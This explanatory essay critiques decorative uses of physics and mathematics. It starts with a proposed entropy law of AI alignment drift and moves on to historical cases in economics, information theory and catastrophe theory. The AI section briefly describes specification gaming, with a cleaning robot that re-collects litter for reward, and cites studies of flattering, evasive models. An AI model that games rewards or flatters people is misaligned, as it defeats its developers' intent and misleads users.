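# Borrowed mathematical prestige and the credibility of AI safety theory

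## What it means to borrow the prestige of mathematics

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Many of its claims concern systems that nobody has built yet, so its researchers rely heavily on theory, which they often write in mathematics from older subjects such as thermodynamics, geometry and decision theory (the study of rational choice). The mathematics sometimes lets them derive or measure something that they couldn't with words alone, but sometimes it mainly makes a claim look better supported than it is, because readers give the claim some of the credit that physics and mathematics earned elsewhere. Critics complained of this unearned credit, or borrowed prestige, in economics and psychology long before AI safety existed.

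In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Samih Fadli (2025) states one worry about AI in both plain and mathematical form. The plain form is that alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, is never finished. Fadli calls it "a dynamic equilibrium requiring ongoing intervention".

The other form is an entropy law. List the goals that a system might be pursuing, g₁ to gₙ, and let p(gᵢ) be the probability that it pursues goal gᵢ. Fadli defines the system's "ethical entropy" as

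S = −Σ p(gᵢ) ln p(gᵢ)

and states as a theorem that, without persistent corrective feedback, dS/dt ≥ 0. In words, S never falls. The model for this is the second law of thermodynamics, and Fadli insists that the analogy is "not merely metaphorical".

The equation appears to add a lot to the plain version, which contains no measurable quantity and so no units. Fadli then derives a threshold for how much corrective work is enough, which an engineer could use if it were right. Whether it is right depends on what the symbols stand for, and judging that takes a little knowledge of how AI systems learn and rather more about entropy.

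### How the systems learn

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The idea predates the computers that made it useful. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the engineer Claude Shannon produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one in real text. Using only a book, he picked a word on a random page, turned to another page, read until the word came up again and copied down the word that followed it. One sample contains the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which almost makes sense. A modern model uses thousands of preceding words and stores what it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

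Developers set the parameters by gradient descent. They compute the loss, which measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. Then they work out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, make those changes, and repeat with a new batch. Each batch is a random sample, so the steps are noisy, and Fadli's law relies on that noise.

To train systems that act, developers often use a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome the system may reach. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. The function seldom captures everything the developers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it collects could earn more points by emptying its bin and collecting the same litter again. Researchers call this specification gaming, and Fadli counts it as the other source of rising entropy.

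### Two quantities called entropy

Fadli's S is Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a system with probability 0.9 on one goal and 0.1 on another,

S = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats.

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all n options are equally likely. Each option then contributes (1/n) ln n, for a total of ln n, which is 0.69 nats for two options and 1.61 for five. This maximum is useful for checking reported figures. Fadli reports a simulated system whose entropy starts at 0.32 nats, with 90% of the probability on the intended goal, and drifts to an average of 1.69. That is above the maximum for five goals, so the system would need at least six.

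The score doesn't depend on which option gets which number. A system with 0.9 on the intended goal and 0.1 on a bad one scores 0.325, and so does a system with those two numbers swapped.

Shannon entropy also has no inherent tendency to rise. Whether it rises or falls depends on the process that changes the probabilities. Shannon proved that it rises when a process makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose two goals again start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If a tenth of each goal's probability moves to the other, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.18, and the entropy rises to 0.47. If instead half of the second goal's probability moves to the first and none moves back, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.20.

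Thermodynamic entropy is a physical quantity. When a body absorbs heat reversibly, its entropy rises by the heat divided by the absolute temperature. Suppose 1,200 joules flow from a large body at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin. The hot body loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cool one gains 4, so the total rises by 1. The reverse flow would lower the total, which the second law rules out for an isolated system.

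The usual explanation is statistical. As Quanta Magazine puts it for heat in an engine, gas particles are more likely to be mixed up than sorted by speed. The explanation also depends on Liouville's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* sets out. The laws of mechanics preserve the volume that a set of states occupies in the space of all possible positions and momenta, so a large region of states cannot all flow into a small one. Gradient descent has no such guarantee, since it is designed to bring many different starting points to the comparatively few settings where the loss is low. This matters for Fadli's reasoning, which appeals to the far greater "volume" of misaligned settings.

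The shared name "entropy" has invited confusion from early on. Shannon noticed that his formula had the same form as one in statistical mechanics, and according to Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, John von Neumann appears to have persuaded him to adopt the word. Warren Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction to* Shannon's theory, told general readers that the measure was "exactly that which is known in thermodynamics as entropy". Attard argues that the two quantities are different and that the second law has no bearing on Shannon's, but LibreTexts' *Maxwells Demon information and computing* holds that nobody has suggested an experimentally verifiable difference between entropy and missing information.

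The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because a probability distribution over an AI system's goals describes no molecules and has no temperature. The LibreTexts example is a single molecule in a cylinder, and in physical systems information and thermodynamic entropy are linked. If the probabilities are those of a system in equilibrium with its surroundings at a fixed temperature, Shannon's formula gives the thermodynamic entropy, as in *Fundamental relation between entropy production and heat current* (2018). By Landauer's principle, resetting one bit of computer memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat (k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature), or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Fadli defines an effective "temperature" for AI proportional to the variance of the training noise, but defining one does not make the second law apply.

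### Theorem, mapping and conclusion

Proofs are about mathematical objects, and people usually want to know about something else. It helps to split a formal argument into three parts:

- The theorem is what follows from the definitions and assumptions.
- The mapping states which thing in the subject each mathematical term stands for.
- The conclusion is the claim about the subject, in words.

A proof shows only that its theorem is true, not that the theorem describes a particular physical system. Two plus two is four, but two litres of alcohol mixed with two litres of water make slightly less than four litres of liquid. The arithmetic is correct, and the mistake is assuming that the volumes add when the liquids are mixed.

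The division follows work in the philosophy of science, chiefly the account Bueno and Colyvan (2011) developed in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*. Soto and Bueno (2019) apply that account to physics in *A Framework for an Inferential Conception of Physical Laws*. On their scheme, a scientist maps the relevant structure of a system into mathematics, derives consequences, and then interprets them. They stress that until a derived result is interpreted, it remains open whether it is informative about the physical world. Nguyen and Frigg (2017) add in *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature* that the mapping cannot be purely mathematical, since somebody has to describe the target in other terms before it has a structure to map. In Fadli's case, that description has to include what counts as a goal.

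The governing equation in Fadli's theorem is dS/dt = σ − γ, where σ is the rate at which entropy arises and γ is the rate at which alignment work removes it. If γ is zero and σ is assumed never to be negative, the law follows in one line. The law therefore depends on the assumption about σ, which is a strong one because training that moves probability towards a single goal lowers S, as the two-goal example shows. The simulation cannot test this assumption. Fadli solved the same equation numerically, using parameter values meant to represent a model of seven billion parameters, and trained no such model. The simulation therefore shows what the equation implies, but not that AI systems obey it.

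The mapping is even weaker. Fadli describes S as a measure of divergence from intended goals, but also writes that S = 0 represents perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one". The condition is needed because a system wholly devoted to the wrong goal also has S = 0, so S does not measure divergence from intended goals.

A month later, Fadli (2025) applied the idea to real models in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, which deserves more credit than the simulation. The method samples 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, and a trained classifier sorts them into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, appropriate refusal, needless refusal, and off-topic. The entropy of these proportions is at most ln 5. Less-aligned models averaged 0.70 nats, and models further trained to follow instructions and human preferences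 averaged 0.12.

But two of the five categories are good behaviour. Suppose a model gets the same borderline question a hundred times and gives fifty safe, useful answers and fifty appropriate refusals. It scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about the same as the less-aligned average, even though none of its replies are bad. A model that gives misaligned help every time scores zero. The entropy measures how inconsistent the replies are. The percentage of replies in the three bad categories would be a better measure of misalignment.

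None of this refutes the conclusion that AI systems drift from their purposes unless people keep working on them, which may well be true. Fadli cites studies of flattering and evasive models that bear on the question. Those studies support the plain-language claim, and defining an entropy does not make that support any stronger.

### Substance and decoration

Fadli's law is an import, meaning that it uses a formalism from one field to describe the subject of another. A formalism is a set of mathematical symbols, definitions and rules of inference, considered apart from what they describe. There is nothing wrong with importing one. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, point out that the standard formula for pricing stock options also solves the equation physicists use for heat flow. Traders can test the formula by comparing its prices with the market's. An imported theorem remains valid, but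 evidence that it describes its original subject does not show that it describes the new one. Lo and Mueller quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who learned early that economics and physics "could share the same formal mathematical theorems" without sharing "the same empirical foundations and certainties".

Mathematics is substantive when the conclusion could not be reached, measured or tested without it, and decorative when removing it would not weaken the real support for the conclusion. The same formula can be substantive in one argument and decorative in another. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* uses entropy to define the limit on how far a message can be compressed, and to estimate that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant. The formula is substantive here because without it there would be no estimate to check. One check was to delete letters from a passage and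 ask a person to restore them.

Shannon's 1948 paper includes a theorem that only this formula meets three reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty. Shannon writes that the theorem is there "chiefly to lend a certain plausibility" to later definitions, whose real justification lies in their implications. Fadli gives the same uniqueness result as the first reason for choosing Shannon entropy. The result is a fair reason to measure spread with entropy, but it gives no reason to think that spread is misalignment.

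The engineer John Pierce saw decorative borrowing in psychology. In 1961, he described authors who attached new terms to old, vague ideas, apparently hoping to clarify them "by a sort of sympathetic magic". Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016) reproduces the passage.

Physics envy is a separate charge: that a field copies the form of physics to gain its standing. Lo and Mueller grant that the ambition brought economics important breakthroughs, and blame it for "a false sense of mathematical precision" in some cases. The charge concerns motive, so it settles little by itself. An envious economist can still be right. (Mathiness, the economist Paul Romer's word, concerns a loose mixing of formal and verbal statements that hides what has been proved.)

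The second law also appeals to people on opposite sides of the argument about AI. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), a post dated the day before Fadli's paper appeared, a sceptic looks to thermodynamics for a principle to counter "bizarre claims around superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability). The sceptic's mapping from thermodynamics to AI needs the same scrutiny.

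### Good and bad reasons for trust

One very good reason to trust mathematics is that other people can find its errors. A proof has explicit assumptions and steps, which a hostile reader can check. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the 0.325. Readers who never check anything also benefit, provided that competent people have checked and would have reported any errors.

A reader who cannot follow "the dominant eigenvalue of the Fisher Information Matrix" in Fadli's abstract may conclude from its difficulty that the author must know what they are doing. But fewer people can check difficult work, so the difficulty is, if anything, a reason for caution until someone has checked it.

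Trust based on where an idea comes from fails in a different way. Experience with heat and engines supports the second law of thermodynamics, but a formula for the spread of an AI system's goals needs its own evidence.

Readers can also check only what an author has stated precisely, and Fadli is more precise than many. Fadli defines S explicitly enough for a reader to compute the bound, and defines the five categories explicitly enough for a reader to show that a well-behaved model can score badly.

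## Physics and information theory in the social sciences, 1870s to 1970s

Economists were using the mathematics of physics about 150 years before Fadli did. In the 1870s a few of them used mechanics as a model to rebuild economics around utility, the satisfaction people get from what they consume. Most of what students learn about prices still comes from their approach, neoclassical economics. Scholars have long disputed whether the physics helped, and both sides have developed detailed arguments.

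### Utility as energy

The English economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), argued that economics must be mathematical because it deals with quantities throughout. His main tool was what economists now call marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more of a good. He compared the laws of exchange to those of a lever in balance, and described his theory as "the mechanics of utility and self-interest", with a method as "sure and demonstrative" as that of statics.

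Léon Walras, a French economist who taught at Lausanne, worked out the lever comparison in symbols. In *Économique et Mécanique* (1909), he considers a person trading two goods with marginal utilities r₁ and r₂ and exchange values v₁ and v₂. At the best point, one more tiny trade adds nothing to total satisfaction. The goods given up must also be worth as much as the goods received. With dq₁ and dq₂ for the small changes in quantity,

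r₁dq₁ + r₂dq₂ = 0 and v₁dq₁ + v₂dq₂ = 0,

so r₁/r₂ = v₁/v₂. If a pear costs twice as much as an apple, the person keeps trading until one more pear would add twice as much satisfaction as one more apple. Walras puts this beside the equation for a steelyard, a balance with unequal arms, on which 2 kilograms hung 30 centimetres from the pivot balance 6 kilograms at 10 centimetres. The only difference he admits is that anyone can observe the lever, while satisfaction is private.

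His own equations contain another difference between the lever and the shopper. The pull on each arm of the lever is constant, so a balanced lever stays balanced when someone tilts it slightly. Marginal utility, however, falls as a person gets more of a good, which is why the shopper has one best basket. The lever has no counterpart to falling marginal utility, which provides most of the economic explanation.

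Walras then compares the market with the solar system and repeats a famous calculation. The moon, about 60 earth radii away, falls 1.36 millimetres towards the earth in a second. Since gravity weakens with the square of distance, a body at the earth's surface should accelerate about 3,600 times faster than the moon, at roughly 9.8 metres per second per second, and it does. This is strong evidence for Newton's law of gravitation but not for a theory of prices. Walras refers readers to his other works for the rest of the economics.

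Léon Walras sent his main book to the mathematician Henri Poincaré in 1901, apparently because another mathematician had criticised it (*4-83. Léon Walras*, Henri Poincaré Papers). Poincaré replied with friendly, exact and good advice, which Walras later printed with an article of his own. Poincaré wrote that a person can prefer one satisfaction to another, but that it means nothing to call one two or three times greater. He said economists could still represent satisfaction by any function that rises whenever satisfaction does. But he considered any conclusion that depends on the choice of function to be of no interest, so economists must eliminate the arbitrary functions before they finish.

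Suppose that a person's utility from x apples and y pears is xy. The person would then exchange apples for pears at a rate of y/x pears per apple. Squaring the utility function leaves that rate unchanged but raises the utility of two apples and three pears from 6 to 36, so only the exchange rate passes Poincaré's test. A physicist couldn't square potential energy in the same way, because forces are its slopes and would change.

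Poincaré remarked that Walras treated people as infinitely selfish and infinitely clear-sighted. He thought the first assumption might do as an approximation, but the second perhaps called for some reservations.

The American economist Irving Fisher carried the comparison furthest. In *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), his doctoral thesis, he set the two subjects side by side. These are the main rows of his table, slightly shortened:

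| Mechanics | Economics |
|---|---|
| Particle | Individual |
| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Work or energy = force × space | Disutility or utility = marginal utility × commodity |
| Force is a vector | Marginal utility is a vector |
| Work and energy are scalars | Disutility and utility are scalars |
| Net energy = total energy − total work | Gain = total utility − total disutility |
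| Equilibrium where net energy is greatest | Equilibrium where gain is greatest |

Fisher, a student of the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, took the mechanics literally enough to have a working model of a market built in 1893. In it, water found its level among connected cisterns. His classes used the model until it wore out. In 1925 Fisher wrote that he had been "more interested in mathematics than in economics" at the time of the thesis.

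But three pages after starting the table, Fisher gives up much of it. He points out that prices depend only on the direction in which a person's utility rises fastest. If that direction is drawn as an arrow, the arrow's length "makes absolutely no difference". He then gives the conditions under which the arrows add up to a total utility. If those conditions fail, he writes, "there is no such quantity as total utility or gain". The theory of prices doesn't need a total utility, so by his own account it doesn't need the row pairing energy with utility either.

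### Mirowski's argument

A century later, the economist and historian Philip Mirowski made the energy comparison the basis of an attack on neoclassical economics as a whole in *More Heat than Light* (1989). The philosopher of economics Wade Hands sets out the argument in a long review, *More Light and Less Heat* (1992). Mirowski argues that the founders committed a "brazen daylight robbery" of nineteenth-century physics, substituting utility for energy to gain the standing of a physical science. He also argues that they understood the physics poorly and never noticed what came with it.

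What came with it starts from a fact about slopes. If a force is the slope of an energy function, the work it does between two points is the same by every route. Mirowski's counterpart is a price that is the slope of a utility function U. For two goods in amounts x and y, with prices p₁ = ∂U/∂x and p₂ = ∂U/∂y, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so

∂p₁/∂y = ∂p₂/∂x.

Suppose that a woman with x kilograms of tea and y of coffee would pay 10 − 2x − y dollars a kilogram for a little more tea, and 8 − x − 2y for a little more coffee. An extra kilogram of coffee lowers her price for tea by a dollar, and an extra kilogram of tea lowers her price for coffee by a dollar. The two effects match, and her prices are the slopes of

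U = 10x + 8y − x² − xy − y².

Now suppose a seller offers her a kilogram of each, a spoonful at a time, and charges the most she would pay for each spoonful. If the tea comes first, she pays $9 for it and then $6 for the coffee. If the coffee comes first, she pays $7 for it and then $8 for the tea. Either way she pays $15, which is also the value of U.

If one number changes, so that she would pay 8 − 2x − 2y for coffee, buying tea first costs her $14 in all and buying coffee first costs her $15. No utility function has these prices as its slopes, because its value would depend on the order in which she bought things. Economists call the question of when such a function exists the integrability problem.

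Mirowski objects to each property that utility would inherit from energy. The order of consumption can matter, and consuming something can change a person's tastes. His main objection concerns conservation. A falling ball loses potential energy and gains the same amount of kinetic energy, so the sum stays constant. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *deconstructing neoclassical utility* (2015), Mirowski explains that the economic version replaces the force with the price vector, and adding up price times quantity gives total expenditure. Conservation would then require the sum of utility and expenditure to be constant, although one is satisfaction and the other is money. That sum also fails Poincaré's test, since squaring the utility function would change it.

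The tea buyer is an unusual case because her utility is measured in dollars, so it can be added to her money. When the seller charges the most she would pay for each spoonful, she pays $15 for goods that are worth $15 to her, and the total value of her goods and money stays the same. But shops charge the same price for every spoonful. At $7 a kilogram for tea and $5 for coffee, she buys a kilogram of each, pays $12, and is $3 better off. A law that kept the total constant would rule out gains from trade, which are the reason people trade. Mirowski is right that economics has no acceptable counterpart to the conservation of energy.

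Shells and Pebbles' *The History of Mathematics in Economics I* says that Irving Fisher's table of mechanical and economic analogies has rows for kinetic energy and conservation, but it has neither. It also reports Mirowski's suggestion that Gibbs "probably" raised the integrability problem and that Fisher didn't see the point. But Fisher stated the problem himself, so it's hard to believe he missed its point. He seems to have taken only the part of mechanics he could use.

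### Replies to Mirowski

Hands accepts most of the history but disputes what follows from it, and he has a technical correction. Modern consumer theory doesn't require prices to be the slopes of utility. A buyer with a fixed income M chooses amounts at which prices are *proportional* to those slopes, and the factor of proportionality can change from one basket to another. The standard integrability condition is therefore a different symmetry. For the amounts x₁ and x₂ that the buyer demands,

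∂x₁/∂p₂ + x₂ ∂x₁/∂M = ∂x₂/∂p₁ + x₁ ∂x₂/∂M.

The second term on each side corrects for the fact that a price rise also makes the buyer poorer.

The difference is visible in the simple case of a man with $60 and the utility function (x + 1)y. He will buy x of the first good and y of the second when their prices are 60/(2x + 1) and 60(x + 1)/[y(2x + 1)], respectively. The first price doesn't depend on y, but the second falls as x rises, so the symmetry required for energy fails. He still maximises utility and meets the standard condition. Hands adds that the stricter, energy-like symmetry has false consequences. One is that demand for every good would grow in the same proportion as income, but food takes a smaller share of spending as households get richer.

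Later critics have sometimes missed this. In *The Futility of Utility*, McCauley (1999) accuses economists of assuming that price is the slope of utility in equilibrium. According to Hands, that fairly describes what the founders wanted, but the standard theory assumes something weaker.

Hands also thinks the comparison did some damage. Economists often picture prices as rising when demand exceeds supply and falling when supply exceeds demand. If the stricter symmetry held, this process would have simple dynamics, like a ball rolling downhill. In the 1940s, Paul Samuelson hoped for a general link between a market's stability and the direction in which its prices respond to change. The link holds under the stricter symmetry, but the weaker condition economists assume doesn't guarantee it. Hands thinks economists wanted the results of the physics but couldn't accept its assumptions.

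He still rejects Mirowski's verdict, because other ideas, such as Adam Smith's invisible hand, and ordinary observation also shaped the theory. Economists wrote that prices rise when demand exceeds supply because that is what happens in most markets. Grattan-Guinness (2010), in *How Influential Was Mechanics in the Development of Neoclassical Economics*, examined eight economists and likewise concluded that mechanics had only a modest influence in practice.

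*Non-natural Social Science* (1993), edited by Neil de Marchi, collects divided responses to Mirowski's work. Avi Cohen found Mirowski's insight into one dispute about capital well substantiated, but thought he had greatly overstated the harm done by the missing conservation principle. Jack Birner criticized Mirowski's philosophy. Mirowski had accused economists of following a hidden agenda, and Birner replied that the same could be said of Mirowski's view of mathematics. Shells and Pebbles describes that view as the belief that a mathematical tool always keeps some of the assumptions of the field where it began.

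Marcel Boumans offers Jan Tinbergen as a counterexample to the claim that importing equations from physics automatically imports a theory of energy. Tinbergen trained under the physicist Paul Ehrenfest before turning to economics, and Boumans argues that he carried over the form of the mathematics without the physical claims.

Samuelson had made a similar point in 1960, though he was happy for economics and physics to share theorems. Smith and Foley (2008), in *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory*, quote his question: "Why should 'utility' be literally identified with entropy, energy, or anything else?" They nevertheless find the cases in which the physical comparison is exact. Prices balance like forces only in economies where everyone values some good, usually money, at a constant rate however much of it they have. The tea buyer does this, but most people don't,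 because an extra dollar means more to someone who has few of them.

### Options and heat

The best answer to Mirowski comes from finance. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes worked out what such a right should cost. After a change of variables, their formula also solves the heat equation, but they didn't have to claim that options physically resemble heat.

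Their argument begins with trading. Suppose that a share price moves at random, in percentage terms, with a constant volatility σ. A trader who holds an option can sell just enough shares to cancel the risk over the next instant. The combined holding is then riskless and must earn the ordinary rate of interest, or other traders could make money for nothing. With an interest rate of zero, this forces the option's value V to satisfy

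∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² = 0,

where S is the share price and t is time. In the heat version, the logarithm of the share price plays the part of position along a metal rod, and a rescaled option value plays the part of temperature. Time runs backwards from the expiry date. At expiry the option's value has a sharp corner at the fixed price, and further from expiry the corner becomes smoother, much as heat flow blurs the boundary between a hot and a cold piece of metal.

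The mathematics is substantive because it yields a price. If a share costs $100 and has a volatility of 20% a year, the formula gives a price of about $7.97 for a one-year option to buy it at $100. Market prices often differ. Since the 1987 stock market crash, options that protect against large falls have tended to cost more than the formula predicts with a single constant volatility. Comparing the formula's prices with market prices therefore showed that its assumption of constant volatility is wrong.

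### Hayek on scientism

In essays of the early 1940s, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the copying of physics as "scientism", by which he meant a "mechanical and uncritical application of habits of thought" to subjects other than those in which they formed. He repeated the criticism in his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*.

Hayek argued that physicists can usually measure whatever their theory treats as important, whereas prices and wages depend on facts scattered among millions of people, which no observer can collect. Economists are therefore tempted to treat whatever they can measure as if it were what matters. His example was the statistical link between total spending and employment. Economists could measure both, and they based policy on the link. Hayek thought unemployment often came from a mismatch between the distribution of demand and that of labour,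 but economists had no comparable figures for this mismatch.

Hayek accepted the use of equations in economics. He said that systems like Walras's could describe the general pattern of a market, but that it was a mistake to expect them to produce actual numbers. This is a useful limit on what to claim for a model, but it is too strict as a general rule. The Black-Scholes option formula produces numbers, and a trader can look up every input except the volatility.

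### The information theory bandwagon

Shannon's theory of communication became fashionable almost at once. Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography *A Mind at Play* (2017) describes a 1953 feature in *Fortune* that compared the theory to relativity and quantum theory. Shannon asked the writer to tone the comparison down, but the writer kept it. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the professional group of radio engineers working on the theory, asked colleagues in an editorial whether they should extend their interests to fields such as management, biology and psychology.

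Shannon answered in 1956 with an editorial, *The Bandwagon*. He complained that publicity had inflated information theory's importance beyond its accomplishments and that scientists in other fields were adopting it partly for the excitement. He warned that its prosperity could collapse overnight once people realised that words like "information", "entropy" and "redundancy" do not solve all problems. He argued that the core of the subject was a branch of mathematics, and that its results had a specific purpose that might not be relevant to psychology or economics.

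In "The Bandwagon" (1956), Claude Shannon expected many concepts from information theory to prove useful in other fields, and he thought some results there were "already quite promising". But he warned that applying the concepts was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and required hypotheses and slow experimental testing. He wanted other information theorists to publish less and to criticise their work more carefully before publication.

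*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, a psychology paper from the same year, is an example of such testing. In it, George Miller considered whether short-term memory holds a fixed amount of information in Shannon's sense. People could repeat back about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. They could also repeat about five short English words, which carry about ten bits each if chosen from a list of a thousand. Since the words carried about fifty bits in total and the digits only nine, memory did not have a fixed capacity in bits. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of familiar chunks, however much information each one contains. Shannon's measure was useful here because it made the prediction precise enough to be proved wrong.

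Soni and Goodman write that the editorial "had the intended effect", but their evidence is mostly recollections of how strongly Shannon felt. Other editorials in the engineers' journal suggest a mixed response. In 1956 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued for keeping the journal open to work that crossed the subject's boundaries. Two years later Peter Elias mocked an imaginary paper called "Information Theory, Photosynthesis, and Religion" and asked authors to stop writing such papers. In 1959 the mathematician Joseph Doob remarked in *Editorial* on how few theoretical results there were, so the field still needed the work Shannon had called for.

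The misuse also began well before Shannon complained. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that most papers on the subject up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work, and that many of the first writers on it hadn't really understood it.

### Catastrophe theory

In the 1970s a new piece of mathematics attracted similar attention. The French mathematician René Thom had studied systems that settle at the bottom of a smooth "potential", as a marble settles in a bowl, while outside conditions slowly change its shape. Sometimes the hollow holding the marble disappears and the marble suddenly rolls into another. Thom called such a jump a catastrophe, and he showed that when only a few conditions vary, nearly all such jumps belong to a short list of standard types.

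The best-known type is the cusp. Its potential is

V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx,

where x is the state of the system and a and b are the outside conditions. The system is in equilibrium where the slope of V is zero:

x³ − ax − b = 0.

The cubic equation x³ − ax − b = 0 can have one real solution or three. The number changes where two solutions merge, and there the derivative 3x² − a is also zero. Substituting a = 3x² into the equation gives b = −2x³, and eliminating x gives 4a³ = 27b².

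With a = 3, equilibria merge at b = 2 and b = −2. Between those values there are three equilibria. At b = 0 they are −1.73, 0 and 1.73, and the middle one is unstable, like a marble on top of a hill. If the system starts in the lower hollow and b slowly rises, the state rises gradually until b reaches 2, where the lower hollow vanishes at x = −1 and the system jumps to x = 2. If b then falls, the system stays in the upper hollow until b reaches −2, where it jumps from x = 1 to x = −2. For values of b between −2 and 2, the state therefore depends on the system's history. When a is negative, there is only one equilibrium and the state changes smoothly.

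The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to many subjects, including stock exchange crashes and the behavior of a dog that is both angry and afraid and may suddenly attack or flee. In 1976 he and four co-authors applied it to prison riots. In their model x is the level of disorder, b is tension among the prisoners, and a is their alienation. When alienation is low, disorder rises gradually with tension. When alienation is high, a quiet prison can erupt without much warning, and calm returns only after tension has fallen well below the level that set off the riot. Zeeman and his co-authors compared the model with 1972 records from Gartree prison in England, using counts of recorded events as stand-ins for tension and alienation.

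In practice, the model implies that restoring the conditions of the day before a riot won't end it. But Thom's theorem gives the model little support. Before applying the theorem, someone has to show that disorder in a prison follows a smooth potential controlled by two conditions. Even then, the theorem describes the cusp only near one point, and only up to a smooth stretching of the axes, so a governor can't use it to work out how much tension is too much.

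In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applied catastrophe theory in *Nature*. They argued that its promoters had made greatly exaggerated claims and had achieved next to nothing in biology and the social sciences. Among other things, they objected to reasoning that the theorems didn't justify and to numbers assigned to things that nobody had properly defined.

Defenders replied in the same journal within weeks. They complained that the critics had neglected the theory's successes in the physical sciences, and they said the social models were hypotheses to be tested further. The first point is correct. The theory explains the bright curves that sunlight makes inside a coffee cup, and engineers use it to study how beams buckle. In those cases the potential is already known from physics, so the mapping rests on measurements made for other reasons. That success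 doesn't carry over to a prison, where the researchers had to assume a potential to use the theory.

The second point was credible only to the extent that later testing supported it. From 1978 the statistician Loren Cobb published methods for fitting a cusp to noisy data, which let researchers test whether it describes a set of records better than a straight line does.

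## Mathematicians and physicists against misused mathematics, 1981 to 2013

The mathematicians who attacked applied catastrophe theory in the 1970s wrote mainly for other scientists. The number theorist Neal Koblitz (1981), in *Mathematics as Propaganda*, took a similar complaint to general readers. He began with a television interview in which Paul Ehrlich, the author of *The Population Bomb*, held up a card with the equation

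D = N × I,

where D is the total damage to the environment, N is the number of people and I is the damage each person does. Ehrlich told viewers it showed that nobody could control pollution while the population kept growing. The host, Johnny Carson, remarked that he had never understood much mathematics but that it all looked impressive.

In the essay, which a Czech journal translated as *Matematika jako propaganda* (1984), Koblitz asks whether the president of a chemical company has the same I, or damage per person, as everyone else. Ehrlich could have answered that I is an average, but that makes the equation true by definition, because I is then total damage (D) divided by the number of people (N). It leaves open whether the number of people matters more than what they do. If a population grows by 10% while the average damage per person halves, total damage falls by 45%.

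### Huntington's equations

Koblitz's more serious target was Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Huntington argued that developing countries become unstable when people's expectations grow faster than the economy and political institutions can cope with. He also put the argument into three equations:

- social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration
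- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

Social mobilization covers changes such as the spread of schooling, newspapers and city life, which lead people to want more.

Koblitz objected that Huntington never explained in what sense these were equations. Huntington gave no units, and Koblitz doubted that a single number could measure any of the seven quantities. If they are ordinary equations, readers may rearrange them, and multiplying them out gives

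social mobilization = economic development × mobility opportunities × political institutionalization × political instability.

It is hard to say what that would mean, let alone how to check it. Koblitz adds that when a friend pointed out such absurdities in a seminar on historical method, the professors and other students objected, and some of them had trouble following the algebra. Koblitz thought equations intimidated people, an idea psychologists later tested by experiment.

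The Yale mathematician Serge Lang started a public dispute over the equations. He had joined the US National Academy of Sciences in 1985, and its social scientists then nominated Huntington for membership. The members rejected Huntington in 1986 and again in 1987. Time reported that Lang led the opposition in an acrimonious debate at the 1987 annual meeting.

Lang objected to much more than Huntington's equations. In The Harvard Crimson's *On a Recent Non-Election to the NAS*, he accused Huntington of giving "the illusion of setting a scientific stage for his statements". He also attacked Huntington's optimism about the Vietnam War and complained that Huntington had published an article based on a State Department study without mentioning the study. Those complaints may have been fair, but they don't affect whether the equations mean anything.

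One of the academy's social scientists said anonymously that the critics had "no tolerance for ambiguity". This is an odd defence of an equation, because writing an ambiguous subject as an equation hides the ambiguity.

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, made a better defence in an exchange with Koblitz in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1988. He argued that the variables could be ordinal, meaning they rank countries without measuring the distances between them. Huntington's opening equation would then mean only that frustration rises with social mobilization and falls with economic development. Social scientists often reason validly from such relations.

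Simon's reading removes the problem of units, but it doesn't cover the countries that interested Huntington most, where mobilization and development rise together. Suppose mobilization goes from 4 to 6 while development goes from 2 to 4. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, so frustration should fall. But only order matters on an ordinal scale, so anyone may replace the mobilization scores with their squares. The ratio then rises from 8 to 9, so frustration should rise. The conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of function, which is the fault Poincaré had warned Walras about.

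On the same page as the equations, Huntington cited a correlation of 0.50 between frustration and instability, which means that one measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. This gives his verbal argument some support. Deleting the equations would leave that argument just as strong, so by that test they were decorative.

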